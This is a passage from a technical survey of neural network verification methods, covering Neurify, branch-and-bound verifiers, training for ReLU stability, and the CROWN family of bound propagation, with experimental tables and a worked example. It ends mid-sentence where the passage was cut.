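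The order of the splits matters too. Liu and colleagues multiply each derivative by the width of the neuron's output range, which puts a first. If the verifier recomputes c's bounds after splitting a, two leaves are enough. For x ≤ 0, c is inactive and f = 0. For x ≥ 0, c's pre-activation bounds shrink to [−0.5, 0.5], its upper line becomes x/2, and f ≥ x − x/2 ≥ 0.

Splitting is more complicated in deeper layers, where Neurify has two expressions for z instead of one. Liu and colleagues therefore describe three cases: both expressions are non-negative, both are non-positive, or the lower one is negative and the upper one positive. In the last case the neuron's phase is still undecided, but the output now lies between 0 and the upper expression without further relaxation.

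### Errors that symbolic bounds still make

Symbolic bounds track shared inputs but not shared neurons. Suppose two labels' scores both add the output of neuron a with weight 1. The neuron should have no effect on the difference between the scores, but the LP in step 2 uses the lower line x/2 for one score and the upper line (x + 1)/2 for the other, which makes the difference 0.5 too low. A user can avoid this in the last layer by adding an output neuron that computes the difference, because the two weights then cancel before any bound is applied.

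The same error can occur between hidden layers. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, reduce it by giving some unstable neurons their own symbols, an idea from the earlier tool NeuroDiff. Later layers carry each symbol along like an extra input, so its occurrences can cancel before the verifier replaces it with the neuron's bounds. Each new symbol makes the expressions longer and hides how the neuron depends on the inputs, which can prevent other terms from cancelling. The verifier therefore has to choose carefully which neurons receive one.

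### Neurify's experiments

Wang and colleagues tested Neurify on nine kinds of network, with a limit of one hour per query. They used eight processor cores and the open-source LP solver lp_solve.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 141 | 37 | 0 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 24 | 784 | 48 | 267 | 233 | 0 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 50 | 784 | 100 | 271 | 194 | 35 |
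| Digits, 2 layers of 512 | 784 | 1,024 | 322 | 41 | 137 |
| Digits, convolutional | 784 | 4,804 | 476 | 91 | 233 |
| Malware, layers of 50 and 50 | 545,334 | 100 | 458 | 21 | 21 |
| Malware, layers of 200 and 10 | 545,334 | 210 | 437 | 22 | 41 |
| Malware, layers of 200 and 200 | 545,334 | 400 | 297 | 27 | 176 |
| Steering, convolutional | 30,000 | 10,276 | 80 | 82 | 58 |

The malware networks classify Android apps, and the property to verify is that adding permissions to a malicious app cannot get it classified as harmless. The steering network outputs an angle for a self-driving car, which must stay within 30 degrees of its original value when the camera image changes slightly.

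The paper's summary and detailed tables differ on which queries were proved and which were violated for the convolutional digit network and the malware networks. For the digit network, the figures above follow the detailed results, in which proofs become rarer as the allowed change grows. For the malware networks, they follow the summary, because the detailed table shows more apps becoming safe as the allowed change grows. That is impossible, since a larger region contains the smaller ones.

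On ACAS Xu, the group compared total times in seconds with those of the two earlier tools:

| Property | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 443,560 | 14,603 | 459 |
| 2 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 16,492 |
| 3 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 601 |
| 4 | 13,920 | 442 | 55 |
| 5 | 23,213 | 217 | 21 |
| 6 | 220,331 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 7 | over 86,400 | 9,240 | 564 |
| 8 | 43,200 | 40 | 33 |
| 9 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 921 |
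| 10 | 23,683 | 11 | 1.2 |

The paper's introduction gives Neurify's average speedup over Reluplex as 5,000 times, while its results section gives "up to" 5,000 times. Neither matches the measured times. Across the fifteen properties, the speedup ranges from about 7 times for property 2 to almost 149,000 times for property 6, with a median of at least 1,000. The ratio of total times is at least 78, because property 2 accounts for most of Neurify's total. The stated average speedup over ReluVal is 20 times, but the fifteen ratios average about 16, and ReluVal was slightly faster on one easy property.

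An independent test supports the broad result. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) reports that Neurify proved property 1 on all 45 networks, while Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, timed out on 13.

Much of Neurify's improvement over ReluVal came from its tighter relaxation. In one comparison, the relaxation removed on average 59.64% more overestimation than ReluVal's symbolic intervals. On the three fully connected digit classifiers, it produced output ranges about half as wide as those from plain interval arithmetic.

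### Where Neurify left cases undecided

Neurify struggled most at intermediate radii, where the bounds were already loose but counterexamples were still rare. The results for 100 images on the convolutional digit network show this clearly, with ε in grey levels:

| ε | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Undecided without splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 93 | 2 | 5 | 18 |
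| 5 | 86 | 2 | 12 | 58 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 90 | 100 |
| 15 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 25 | 0 | 55 | 45 | 100 |

At ε = 5, splitting neurons settled 46 more images than the relaxation alone. From ε = 10 upwards, almost all the results it added were counterexamples rather than proofs. Results for the steering network followed the same pattern at smaller radii. With changes of up to two levels per pixel, Neurify proved one of ten images safe, found counterexamples for two and left seven undecided. At eight levels, it found counterexamples for all ten.

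The running time grows exponentially with the depth of the splits, so a user can watch the depth to judge whether a run is likely to finish.

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, gave each of five verifiers one processor core and one hour per query. On 2,500 queries about networks for small colour photographs, Neurify solved 915, more than any of the other four. On 2,500 queries about digit classifiers, it solved 871, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet, another verifier that uses symbolic intervals. Most of Neurify's failures on the digits came from its software rather than its method, because it could not read networks whose input images have three dimensions.

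### Input splitting or neuron splitting

Neurify changed both the bounds and the splits, so its overall speedup does not show which kind of split is better. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by adding Neurify's relaxation to ReluVal while keeping ReluVal's input splitting. On the fully connected digit classifiers, with ten minutes per image, the relaxation helped ReluVal settle 15% more cases on average. Replacing input splitting with neuron splitting then helped it settle up to 65% more.

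The number of neuron splits depends on how many neurons are unstable, not on how many inputs the network has, so Neurify could handle malware networks with more than half a million inputs but only a few hundred neurons. In an image classifier, which has many unstable neurons as well as many inputs, fixing the phase of an influential neuron eliminates that neuron's relaxation error, while narrowing the range of one pixel changes little.

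When a network has few inputs, splitting the input region has an advantage over splitting neurons. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* explains that a smaller input box makes it easy to tighten the bounds in every layer, while splitting a neuron may not tighten the bounds in earlier layers. One split of a five-dimensional input region can therefore fix many neurons as active or inactive. Kern and colleagues returned to input splitting for this reason. Their ACAS Xu verifier, DPNeurifyFV, bisects the inputs but keeps Neurify's separate treatment of lower and upper expressions.

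Input splitting also works with smooth activation functions such as tanh, which have no finite set of linear phases. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that splitting such neurons can tighten the bounds but cannot make a verifier complete. For ReLU networks, splitting neurons can make a verifier complete, but Kern and colleagues point out that their input-splitting verifier is not complete, since repeatedly halving a box may never fix every neuron's phase.

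### A smaller role for the LP solver

Neurify combines features of the early verifiers and those that followed. Like Reluplex and Planet, it splits neurons and uses an LP solver to check each subproblem. But it bounds individual neurons by matrix multiplication, whereas Planet and MIPVerify solved thousands of LPs to do this. This made it feasible to verify networks with thousands of ReLUs, at least for small input changes.

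The remaining LPs enforce the chosen phases, which Neurify's forward pass cannot do by itself. In the running example, c is inactive only when x is at most 0.5. The forward pass can set c's output to 0, but if it computes bounds over the original box, it still allows values of x up to 1. The LP excludes values above 0.5 because it contains the constraint x − 0.5 ≤ 0. Neurify must therefore call the solver for every subproblem, and a hard query can produce many thousands of them.

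## Branch and bound: one frame for the early verifiers, and what limited them

Katz and Ehlers presented Reluplex and Planet as relatives of SMT and SAT solvers, while the mixed-integer encodings come from optimisation. Bunel and colleagues argue that all of these tools run the same algorithm, branch and bound, which repeatedly splits a problem into subproblems and discards each one whose bound proves the property. On this view the tools differ only in a few replaceable components, so a researcher can change one at a time and measure the effect.

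### The algorithm

Suppose the network has a single output and the property holds if the minimum of that output over the input region is at least zero. The algorithm stores a list of open subproblems, each with a lower bound on its minimum, and the smallest output it has found on any real input. It then repeats these steps:

1. **Pick** a subproblem from the list.
2. **Split** it into parts that together cover it, for example by fixing one neuron's phase or by halving the range of one input.
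3. **Bound each part from below**, by minimising the output over a relaxation.
4. **Bound each part from above**, by running the network on an input from that part. Any input will do, because the minimum cannot exceed the output there.
5. **Discard** every part whose lower bound is above the smallest output found so far, because the minimum cannot lie there. The other parts go on the list.
6. **Stop** when the lowest bound on the list is within a small tolerance of the smallest output found.

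On the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.25 at x = 0. The real network outputs 0 there, so the minimum lies between −0.25 and 0. Splitting neuron c gives a lower bound of 0 with c inactive and 0.5 with c active. The algorithm discards the active case. The remaining bound equals the smallest output found, so the minimum is exactly 0 and the algorithm stops.

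A verifier only has to determine the sign of the minimum, so it can start with zero as the lowest output found so far. It then discards every part with a positive lower bound, and the property is proved if the list becomes empty. Any input with a negative output is a counterexample and ends the search. Step 3 can also be a feasibility test that checks whether the relaxation allows an output of zero or less.

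### How each early tool fits

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, the 2020 extension of the paper, adds ReluVal and Neurify to the comparison.

| Tool | Search order | Splitting rule | Bounding method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | no priority | neurons that need repeated repairs | LP with a constant upper limit on each output | loose relaxation |
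| Planet | no priority | undecided neurons, unranked | LP with triangles built before the search | no ranking of neurons, no early search for counterexamples |
| MIP solver | the solver's own rules | 0/1 variables with fractional values | LP equivalent to the triangles | no use of the network's layer structure |
| ReluVal | no priority | input with the largest estimated effect | symbolic intervals | splits achieve little when there are many inputs |
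| Neurify | no priority | neuron with the largest estimated effect | symbolic lines, then a small LP | lower line looser than the triangle |

Reluplex's repairs correspond to step 4. If they satisfy every ReLU, the result is a counterexample, but if they fail, a counterexample may still exist. Its test of the linear constraints corresponds to step 3. Bunel and colleagues describe these constraints as including d ≥ z, one side of Planet's triangle. The 2017 tableau lacks it, so the original tool was looser than they suggest. Even with this constraint, the lower bound on the running example is −0.5, compared with −0.25 from Planet's triangles.

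The basic algorithm omits one strength of Reluplex and Planet, which is that both learn from contradictions.

### The 2018 comparison

Bunel and colleagues used the frame to build three new verifiers. All three pick the subproblem with the lowest bound, test random inputs for counterexamples, and recompute every neuron's bounds with LPs after each split. They differ in how they split:

- **reluBaB** splits the first unstable neuron in the earliest layer that has one.
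- **BaB** halves the widest input range.
- **BaBSB** estimates how much each possible input split would raise the lower bound and makes the best one. The estimate uses a method by Wong and Kolter that needs only a backward pass through the network, so it takes far less time than an LP.

They compared these with Reluplex, Planet and two methods that use Gurobi, BlackBox and MIPplanet. BlackBox gives Gurobi the ReLUs without any bounds. MIPplanet uses the mixed-integer encoding with the bounds l and u from Planet's relaxation, minimises the output, and stops at the first negative value. Each run was limited to one processor core, 20 GB of memory and two hours. They counted an invalid counterexample as a failure.

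Ehlers' 500 collision queries were easy for most of the tools, so they mainly tested accuracy. BlackBox returned several invalid counterexamples, as did versions of the mixed-integer encoding that looked for any feasible solution instead of minimising the output. Those versions stopped at solutions with an output of exactly zero, and the large constants in the encoding made some of these solutions inaccurate. MIPplanet avoided this error by minimising the output.

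The methods differed more clearly on the 188 ACAS Xu queries. Reluplex, the best of the existing tools, solved 149 of them (79.26%) in two hours. BaBSB solved 185 (98.40%) within one hour. The paper claims a speed-up of almost two orders of magnitude because BaBSB matched Reluplex's two-hour share in roughly a hundredth of the time.

The third set, PCAMNIST, has 27 queries on small networks that decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Each query varies the number of inputs, the width, the depth or the margin by which the property is true or false. No method solved more than half of the set. Running times rose with the number of inputs and the width, and properties with a small margin were much harder. These trends were similar across methods, which suggests that some queries are hard for any method of this kind, but 27 queries are too few to establish this.

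### Where the speed-up came from

Bunel and colleagues measured each method's average time per subproblem on 20 of the ACAS Xu queries. Dividing the two-hour time limit by that average gives the number of subproblems each method could visit.

| Method | Seconds per subproblem | Subproblems in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Planet | 0.0015 | 4,800,000 |
| MIPplanet | 0.017 | 424,000 |
| Reluplex | 0.30 | 24,000 |
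| reluBaB | 1.69 | 4,300 |
| BaBSB | 1.81 | 4,000 |
| BaB | 2.11 | 3,400 |

BaBSB was among the slowest methods per subproblem but solved the most queries, because its bounds and splits left far fewer subproblems to visit. Much of this reduction came from choosing better inputs to split, since BaBSB differs from BaB only in that choice and visited about a tenth as many subproblems. Splitting inputs instead of neurons made little difference by itself, as reluBaB and BaB performed similarly. But it made the fast estimates usable, because they were designed for simple input boxes.

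The paper attributes the rest of the gain to recomputing the bounds after every split. In a separate test on shrinking input regions, recomputing gave clearly tighter bounds than keeping the original triangles, especially on the deeper ACAS Xu network. The main evidence from the search is that reluBaB far outperformed Planet, which also splits neurons and uses triangles. This comparison is less controlled than the one between BaB and BaBSB, because reluBaB also tests inputs for counterexamples and uses bounds to choose the next subproblem.

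The new methods also used Gurobi to solve their LPs, while Reluplex and Planet used GLPK, which had made MIPVerify ten times slower on one network. Part of the hundredfold speed-up over Reluplex may therefore come from the LP solver, although running in Python probably slowed the new methods somewhat.

### Convolutional networks and BaBSR

Recomputing every bound with LPs works for networks with 300 neurons but not for those with thousands. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* therefore introduces BaBSR, which splits neurons and solves only one LP per subproblem, to bound the output. It takes the other bounds from interval arithmetic or Wong and Kolter's method, whichever gives the tighter bound.

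BaBSR chooses the neuron whose split should raise the lower bound most. For a neuron with pre-activation bounds l and u and bias b, let s = u/(u − l) be the slope of the triangle's upper side. Let g be the amount by which the bound on the network's output falls per unit of the neuron's output, as computed in the backward pass. The score is

| min(s·g·b, (s − 1)·g·b) − u·l/(u − l) · max(g, 0) |.

The two entries in the minimum each estimate how the bias term changes, the first if the neuron becomes inactive and the second if it becomes active. The last term is the relaxation error that the split removes. It is zero for a neuron that raises the output, because minimising already pushes that neuron to the exact lower edge of its triangle.

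In the running example, neuron a has g = −1 and b = 0, so its score is 0. Neuron c has g = 1, b = −0.5 and s = 0.25. The minimum is −0.125, the removed error is 0.375, and the score is 0.25. BaBSR therefore splits c, and the two resulting cases prove the property. The estimate is exact in this example, since the weaker case raises the bound by 0.25, from −0.25 to 0.

One backward pass computes every neuron's score, but each score leaves out how a split affects other neurons. The score also works poorly on convolutional layers with mostly zero weights, so BaBSR splits neurons in those layers only once all other scores are small.

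The tests used two digit classifiers with two convolutional layers each, one with 1,226 ReLUs and one with 4,804. The smaller network had 1,200 queries and the larger had 1,000, with radii from 0.11 to 0.175 and a one-hour limit. A preliminary round used only queries that MIPplanet could solve within 100 seconds. Planet, Reluplex, Neurify and reluBaB timed out on all of them at that limit, and BaBSB solved only some.

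A rough calculation explains reluBaB's failure. An LP on the smaller network took 0.17 seconds, so solving two for each of the 1,226 neurons would take up to seven minutes before the first split. The evidence is weaker for the other tools, because the 100-second limit was short and the selection favoured MIPplanet. Neurify had proved many queries on a convolutional network of the larger size, but at radii of about 0.02 or less.

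In the full test on the smaller network, BaBSR was much faster than MIPplanet on easy queries, but its lead shrank as the queries got harder, and MIPplanet did slightly better on the hardest ones. The paper suggests that the scores become unreliable after many splits. On the larger network, BaBSR clearly outperformed MIPplanet throughout. Each LP there took several seconds, so BaBSR probably never made enough splits for the scores to become unreliable.

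*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* also introduces the TwinStream networks, whose neurons are strongly correlated, to study the trade-off between tighter bounds and better splits. Each one contains two identical copies of a small random network and subtracts one copy's output from the other's, so the final output is always the same constant. Many neurons change phase together, so scoring them separately is misleading. MIPplanet performed best on these networks, and BaBSR was among the weakest of the methods that split neurons. Because the weights are random, the result is weak evidence about trained networks, but it shows that no splitting rule is best on every network.

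### Three causes of the scaling limit

The number of subproblems, the time each one takes and the looseness of the bounds all limit how far these tools scale.

**The number of subproblems** can double with each level of splitting. It depends on how many neurons are unstable and how well the splitting rule picks the ones that matter. BaBSB's tenfold advantage over BaB came entirely from its splitting rule.

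**The time per subproblem** depends mostly on the LP solver. In a bounding test by Liu and colleagues, Planet's LPs took 30 seconds, while Wong and Kolter's method took about 1.1 milliseconds and gave the tightest bounds after Planet's. The implementations were simplified, so the ratio of about 27,000 is only a rough guide. LP solvers are also hard to run in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs). *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced most of the LPs with bound propagation on a GPU and reports a speed-up of around 30 times over basic LP-based branch and bound. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a speed-up of up to three orders of magnitude. Both figures are partly due to the change of hardware.

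**Loose bounds** delay a verifier in discarding subproblems, and bounds usually get looser in deeper layers. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) used both interval arithmetic and MIPVerify's tighter bounds to count unstable neurons in a three-layer digit classifier. The two counts agreed in the first layer and differed by 2% in the second. In the third, interval arithmetic marked 70 neurons as unstable and MIPVerify only 32.

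More inputs also make the relaxation looser. If every input can change by up to ε, a first-layer pre-activation can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With ε = 0.1 and weights of average size 0.05, the maximum change is 0.025 for five inputs and 3.92 for 784. These ranges are exact, but a wider range makes a neuron more likely to be unstable and gives it a larger triangle.

An example shows how the three causes interact. Suppose the first relaxation gives a lower bound of −2, proving the property requires a bound of 0, and each split raises the bound of the weaker subproblem by 0.1. The search then needs about 20 levels of splits, and a full tree of that depth has 2²¹ − 1, or about 2.1 million, subproblems.

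| Change | Levels | Subproblems | Time per subproblem | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2.1 million | 2 s | 49 days |
| Faster bounds | 20 | 2.1 million | 1 ms | 35 minutes |
| First bound of −1 | 10 | 2,047 | 2 s | 68 minutes |
| Gain of 0.2 per split | 10 | 2,047 | 2 s | 68 minutes |

Halving the distance to the required bound saves nearly as much time as making each subproblem 2,000 times faster. Real trees are uneven and the gain varies from split to split, so the estimate can easily be wrong by a large factor. It still helps distinguish a run that needs another hour from one that will never finish.

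### Diagnosing a slow run from its log

Four numbers help identify the cause: the count of unstable neurons, the root bound (the lower bound before any split), the time per subproblem, and the gain in the bound per split. If the log does not give the time per subproblem, a user can divide the elapsed search time by the number of subproblems. The gain is harder to read because the overall bound is the lowest among the open subproblems and may not move for a while. If the solver always picks the subproblem with the lowest bound, a user can measure how much the overall bound rises each time the number of subproblems doubles. If it rises by 0.1 per doubling and is still 1 below the value required for a proof, the run needs about ten more doublings, or roughly 1,000 times the work so far.

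| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The unstable count falls sharply with a tighter bounding method | loose bounds | more time on bounds before the search |
| The count stays high even with tight bounds | many neurons that may really change phase | a smaller input region or another network |
| The root bound is far below the required value, while the smallest output found is well above it | loose relaxation | a tighter relaxation |
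| The smallest output found is barely above the required value | a small margin | a weaker property, or a much longer run |
| Each split gains a lot, but subproblems take seconds | slow LPs | bound propagation, ideally on a graphics processor |
| Subproblems are fast, but the bound hardly moves | poor splits or a loose relaxation | another splitting rule first, then tighter bounds |

The unstable count depends on the bounding method. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU is stable is NP-hard, so a verifier may label a stable neuron as unstable. Comparing the counts from two methods is therefore more informative than either count alone.

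Xiao and colleagues report that some queries took a long time despite having few unstable neurons. One of their networks for colour photographs averaged 54 unstable neurons and took 22 seconds per image, while a digit classifier with 101 took half a second.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

The network may matter as much as the tool, which is one objection to comparing solvers in this way. Xiao and colleagues tested this by changing the training while keeping the verifier, MIPVerify, and the network's original architecture fixed. They mainly added a penalty of −tanh(1 + u·l) for each neuron, where l and u are the neuron's lower and upper bounds. The product u·l is negative for an unstable neuron and positive for a stable one whose bounds are both nonzero, so minimising the penalty pushes neurons towards stability. They computed the bounds with interval arithmetic, which is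 fast enough to use during training.

The table shows their results for digits at ε = 0.1. Each row adds one step to the row above.

| Training | Test accuracy | Unstable ReLUs | Proved robust | Solving time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 99.17% | 1,518 | 19.00% | 2,970 |
| Penalty on large weights | 99.00% | 505 | 82.17% | 22.0 |
| Removal of tiny weights | 98.99% | 503 | 89.13% | 11.7 |
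| Removal of ReLUs that rarely change phase | 98.94% | 278 | 91.58% | 6.4 |
| Stability penalty | 98.68% | 101 | 94.33% | 0.5 |

The times are not strictly comparable, because the first row covers only 100 images with a limit of one hour each, while the others cover 10,000 images with a limit of two minutes. The difference in times is still far larger than BaBSB's hundredfold speed-up over Reluplex. The adversarially trained network was probably robust on most images, since a strong attack fooled it on only about 5%, but the verifier could not prove it.

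Removing tiny weights almost halved the solving time, probably because sparser weights make each LP easier. It barely changed the number of unstable neurons, so not all of the gain comes from stability. The stability penalty made verification 4 to 13 times faster on digits and 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on colour photographs.

On harder tasks, the stability penalty can reduce accuracy substantially. For colour photographs at ε = 8/255, it raised the share of images proved robust from 7% to 20% but lowered test accuracy from 51% to 40%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier for these images may need more unstable neurons.

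Later training methods keep more neurons stable at large radii. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) reports that more than half of the neurons in one network remained stable at a radius of 0.3, while competing methods left almost none stable. Even so, the verifier could not confirm all of that network's properties. It finished sooner on a competing network, but only because it quickly found that many of the properties were false.

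The objection is strong enough that comparing solvers means little unless they all run on the same networks. Better solvers are still needed, because many users have to verify a network they cannot retrain. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) points out that a proof about a modified network does not apply to the original. Its method leaves the network unchanged and looks for neurons that become stable within a subproblem, after earlier splits have narrowed the remaining inputs.

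## Bound propagation inside branch and bound: CROWN, α-CROWN and β-CROWN

BaBSR solves an LP for every subproblem to bound the output, and Neurify solves one to enforce the phases it has chosen. Later verifiers get equally good bounds almost entirely from matrix multiplication. CROWN passes linear bounds backwards through the network, α-CROWN tunes those bounds until they match the LP's value, and β-CROWN adds the split constraints. A graphics processor can compute these bounds for many subproblems at once, so a verifier can search a far larger tree.

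### The backward pass of CROWN

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN. CROWN starts at the output and rewrites it in terms of each earlier layer in turn, whereas Neurify builds its expressions forwards from the input.

Suppose the expression Σ Aⱼ · dⱼ + constant is a lower bound on the network's output, where dⱼ is the output of neuron j in some layer. For the last hidden layer this expression is exact, and the coefficients Aⱼ are the weights of the output neuron. CROWN then replaces each dⱼ by an expression in the neuron's pre-activation zⱼ, chosen so that the total can only fall:

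- If the neuron is active, dⱼ becomes zⱼ.
- If the neuron is inactive, dⱼ becomes 0.
- If the neuron is unstable and Aⱼ is positive, a smaller dⱼ lowers the total, so CROWN uses a lower line, dⱼ ≥ α · zⱼ.
- If the neuron is unstable and Aⱼ is negative, a larger dⱼ lowers the total, so CROWN uses the upper side of the triangle, dⱼ ≤ u(zⱼ − l)/(u − l).

The lower line αz is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

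Each zⱼ is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias. Substituting that sum gives a new set of coefficients, one layer closer to the input. At the input the result is

f(x) ≥ Σ Aₖ · xₖ + constant.

This expression reaches its minimum over a box when each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit, as in ReluVal. If every input can move by up to ε in either direction from x₀, the minimum is the value at x₀ minus ε · Σ |Aₖ|.

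In the running example, f = d_a − d_c. The coefficient of d_a is 1, so CROWN uses the lower line αx. The coefficient of d_c is −1, so it uses the upper line (x + 1)/4. This gives

f(x) ≥ αx − (x + 1)/4 = (α − 0.25)x − 0.25,

and the minimum over [−1, 1] is −0.25 − |α − 0.25|.

CROWN fixes α before the pass. The usual rule sets α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, which leaves the smaller area between the two lines. Neuron a has bounds [−1, 1], so both choices leave the same area. A slope of 0 gives a bound of −0.5, and a slope of 1 gives −1. Neurify's parallel line corresponds to α = 0.5 and also gives −0.5. Zhang and colleagues report that choosing the slope neuron by neuron raised the provable radius by up to 26% over Fast-Lin, which uses parallel lines like Neurify's.

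Working backwards also avoids Neurify's error with shared neurons, because CROWN adds up a neuron's effects in the single coefficient Aⱼ before it chooses a line.

The backward pass needs bounds l and u for every unstable neuron. CROWN computes them by treating each hidden neuron as an output and running a backward pass from it. This takes one set of passes per layer, and passes from deeper layers are longer. Even so, Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

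Current implementations skip much of this work. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a C++ tool that first runs interval arithmetic on the whole network, then runs backward passes only for layers that still contain unstable neurons. It never runs them for the first layer, because interval bounds are already exact there.

### Thousands of subproblems in one pass

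A backward pass is a fixed sequence of matrix multiplications and simple operations on each neuron. Two subproblems of the same query share the same weights and differ only in the lines they use for each neuron. A verifier can therefore stack the coefficients of many subproblems into one array and multiply them by the same weight matrix together. Graphics processors are built for this kind of calculation, but they are a poor match for the simplex method because each pivot depends on the one before it and different LPs need different pivots.

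Memory limits the number of subproblems in a batch. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang and colleagues used batches of up to 4,096 subproblems on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. For a residual network the limit was 8, so only small networks allow thousands of subproblems to be processed at once.

Batching also lets the verifier split hundreds of open subproblems at once, instead of only the one with the lowest bound. If the property holds, this wastes no work, because the proof must settle every open subproblem anyway.

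### α-CROWN: tuning the lower line

In *Fast and Complete*, Xu and colleagues treat the slopes as variables and raise the bound by gradient steps, resetting any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1. Every allowed slope gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after any number of steps. They used 100 steps before the first split and at most 10 for each later subproblem.

In the running example, suppose α starts at 0, where the bound is −0.5. Steps of 0.1 raise the bound to −0.4 and then to −0.3. The next step overshoots the maximum at α = 0.25 and lands on α = 0.3, where the bound is again −0.3, so the steps have to shrink. At the maximum, the coefficient of x is zero and the bound is −0.25, the same value the triangle LP gave.

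This agreement holds in general. Every LP has a dual, a second optimisation problem. Each solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the LP's minimum, and the best of these bounds equals that minimum. Salman and colleagues showed that the slopes correspond to variables of the dual, so if l and u are fixed, the best slopes give a bound equal to the LP's minimum.

α-CROWN can also do better than an LP. The bounds l and u in later layers depend on the slopes in earlier ones, so the gradient steps can tighten them as well and shrink the triangles. An LP cannot treat l and u as variables, because the triangle's upper side multiplies and divides by them. In one test, an LP built on untuned CROWN bounds was much tighter than CROWN itself, but α-CROWN soon overtook it. A new LP built on the tuned bounds was slightly tighter again.

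*Fast and Complete* has a misprint in its formula for the lower bound, which minimises over α but should maximise. LeCates and Wu give the correct form.

Tuning a separate set of slopes for each hidden neuron's bounds would take too many variables, because the total would grow with the square of the number of neurons. *Fast and Complete* uses one set of slopes for all bounds, while *Beta-CROWN* uses a separate set for each layer whose bounds it computes.

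### Root bounds on the running example

The table lists each method's lower bound on f before any split and without using the violation as a constraint.

| Method | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program with M = 1,000 | −499.75 |
| CROWN with slope 1 | −1 |
| Interval arithmetic | −0.5 |
| Reluplex, linear constraints only | −0.5 |
| ReluVal | −0.5 |
| Neurify | −0.5 |
| CROWN with slope 0 | −0.5 |
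| Mixed-integer program with M = 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Planet's triangles | −0.25 |
| Mixed-integer program with separate l and u | −0.25 |
| α-CROWN | −0.25 |
| True minimum | 0 |

The property requires −0.1, so none of these bounds proves it. Some of them tie at −0.5 because the network is small. In deeper networks, symbolic bounds are usually much tighter than plain intervals.

### Why tuning cannot replace splitting

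No choice of lines can give a bound above −0.25 in this example, because the bounds l and u are already exact and the triangle is the tightest relaxation of a single ReLU. Salman and colleagues proved that every method that relaxes each layer separately has such a limit, whether it solves the relaxed problem directly or through a dual.

They measured the ceiling on digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The table shows the share of test images that the network misclassifies or might misclassify after some change within ε. An attack gives a lower limit on this share, and proofs give an upper limit. The mixed-integer solver had a time limit of one hour per image.

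| Training and ε | Attack | Mixed-integer solver | Best per-layer relaxation | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With an LP-based bound, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For at least 27% of the images, the solver proved the adversarially trained network robust when even the best relaxation could not. For the network trained with an LP-based bound, the relaxation came within 3 percentage points of the exact answer. The ceiling is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for networks that were not trained to be verifiable.

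Salman and colleagues attribute part of the error to the relaxation ignoring how neurons in the same layer vary together. Each unstable neuron also adds its own error, which splitting that neuron removes.

Wang and colleagues tested how much this helps on an adversarially trained digit classifier with ε = 0.3:

| Method | Images proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1.0% | 0.1 s |
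| α-CROWN | 14.0% | 2.7 s |
| LP with α-CROWN's bounds | 14.0% | 40 s |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 43.4% | over 20 h |
| β-CROWN with splitting | 70.5% | 21 s |

An attack showed that at most 76.5% of the images could be robust. The LP took 15 times as long as α-CROWN and verified no more images, while splitting verified five times as many. The semidefinite relaxation is not limited by the ceiling, because it also uses quadratic constraints that link neurons, but it was far too slow to compete. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also exceed the ceiling without splitting, using the constraints on each neuron's inputs described in the Planet section.

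### β-CROWN: adding the split constraints

When a verifier splits a neuron, CROWN can replace the neuron's two lines with the exact one. But as in Neurify's forward pass, the final minimisation still covers the whole input box. In the running example, splitting a and making it active gives

f(x) ≥ x − (x + 1)/4 = 0.75x − 0.25.

Its minimum over [−1, 1] is −1, at x = −1, where a is inactive. This bound is worse than the −0.25 that α-CROWN gave before the split.

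β-CROWN corrects this with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard way to move a constraint into the quantity being minimised. For a split with z ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts βz from the lower bound, where β is any number of at least 0. On every input in the branch, z is not negative, so the subtraction can only lower the expression and the bound stays valid. Outside the branch, z is negative and the subtraction raises the expression, which makes those inputs less attractive to the minimisation. For a split with z ≤ 0, the verifier adds βz instead.

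For the two branches of a, this gives:

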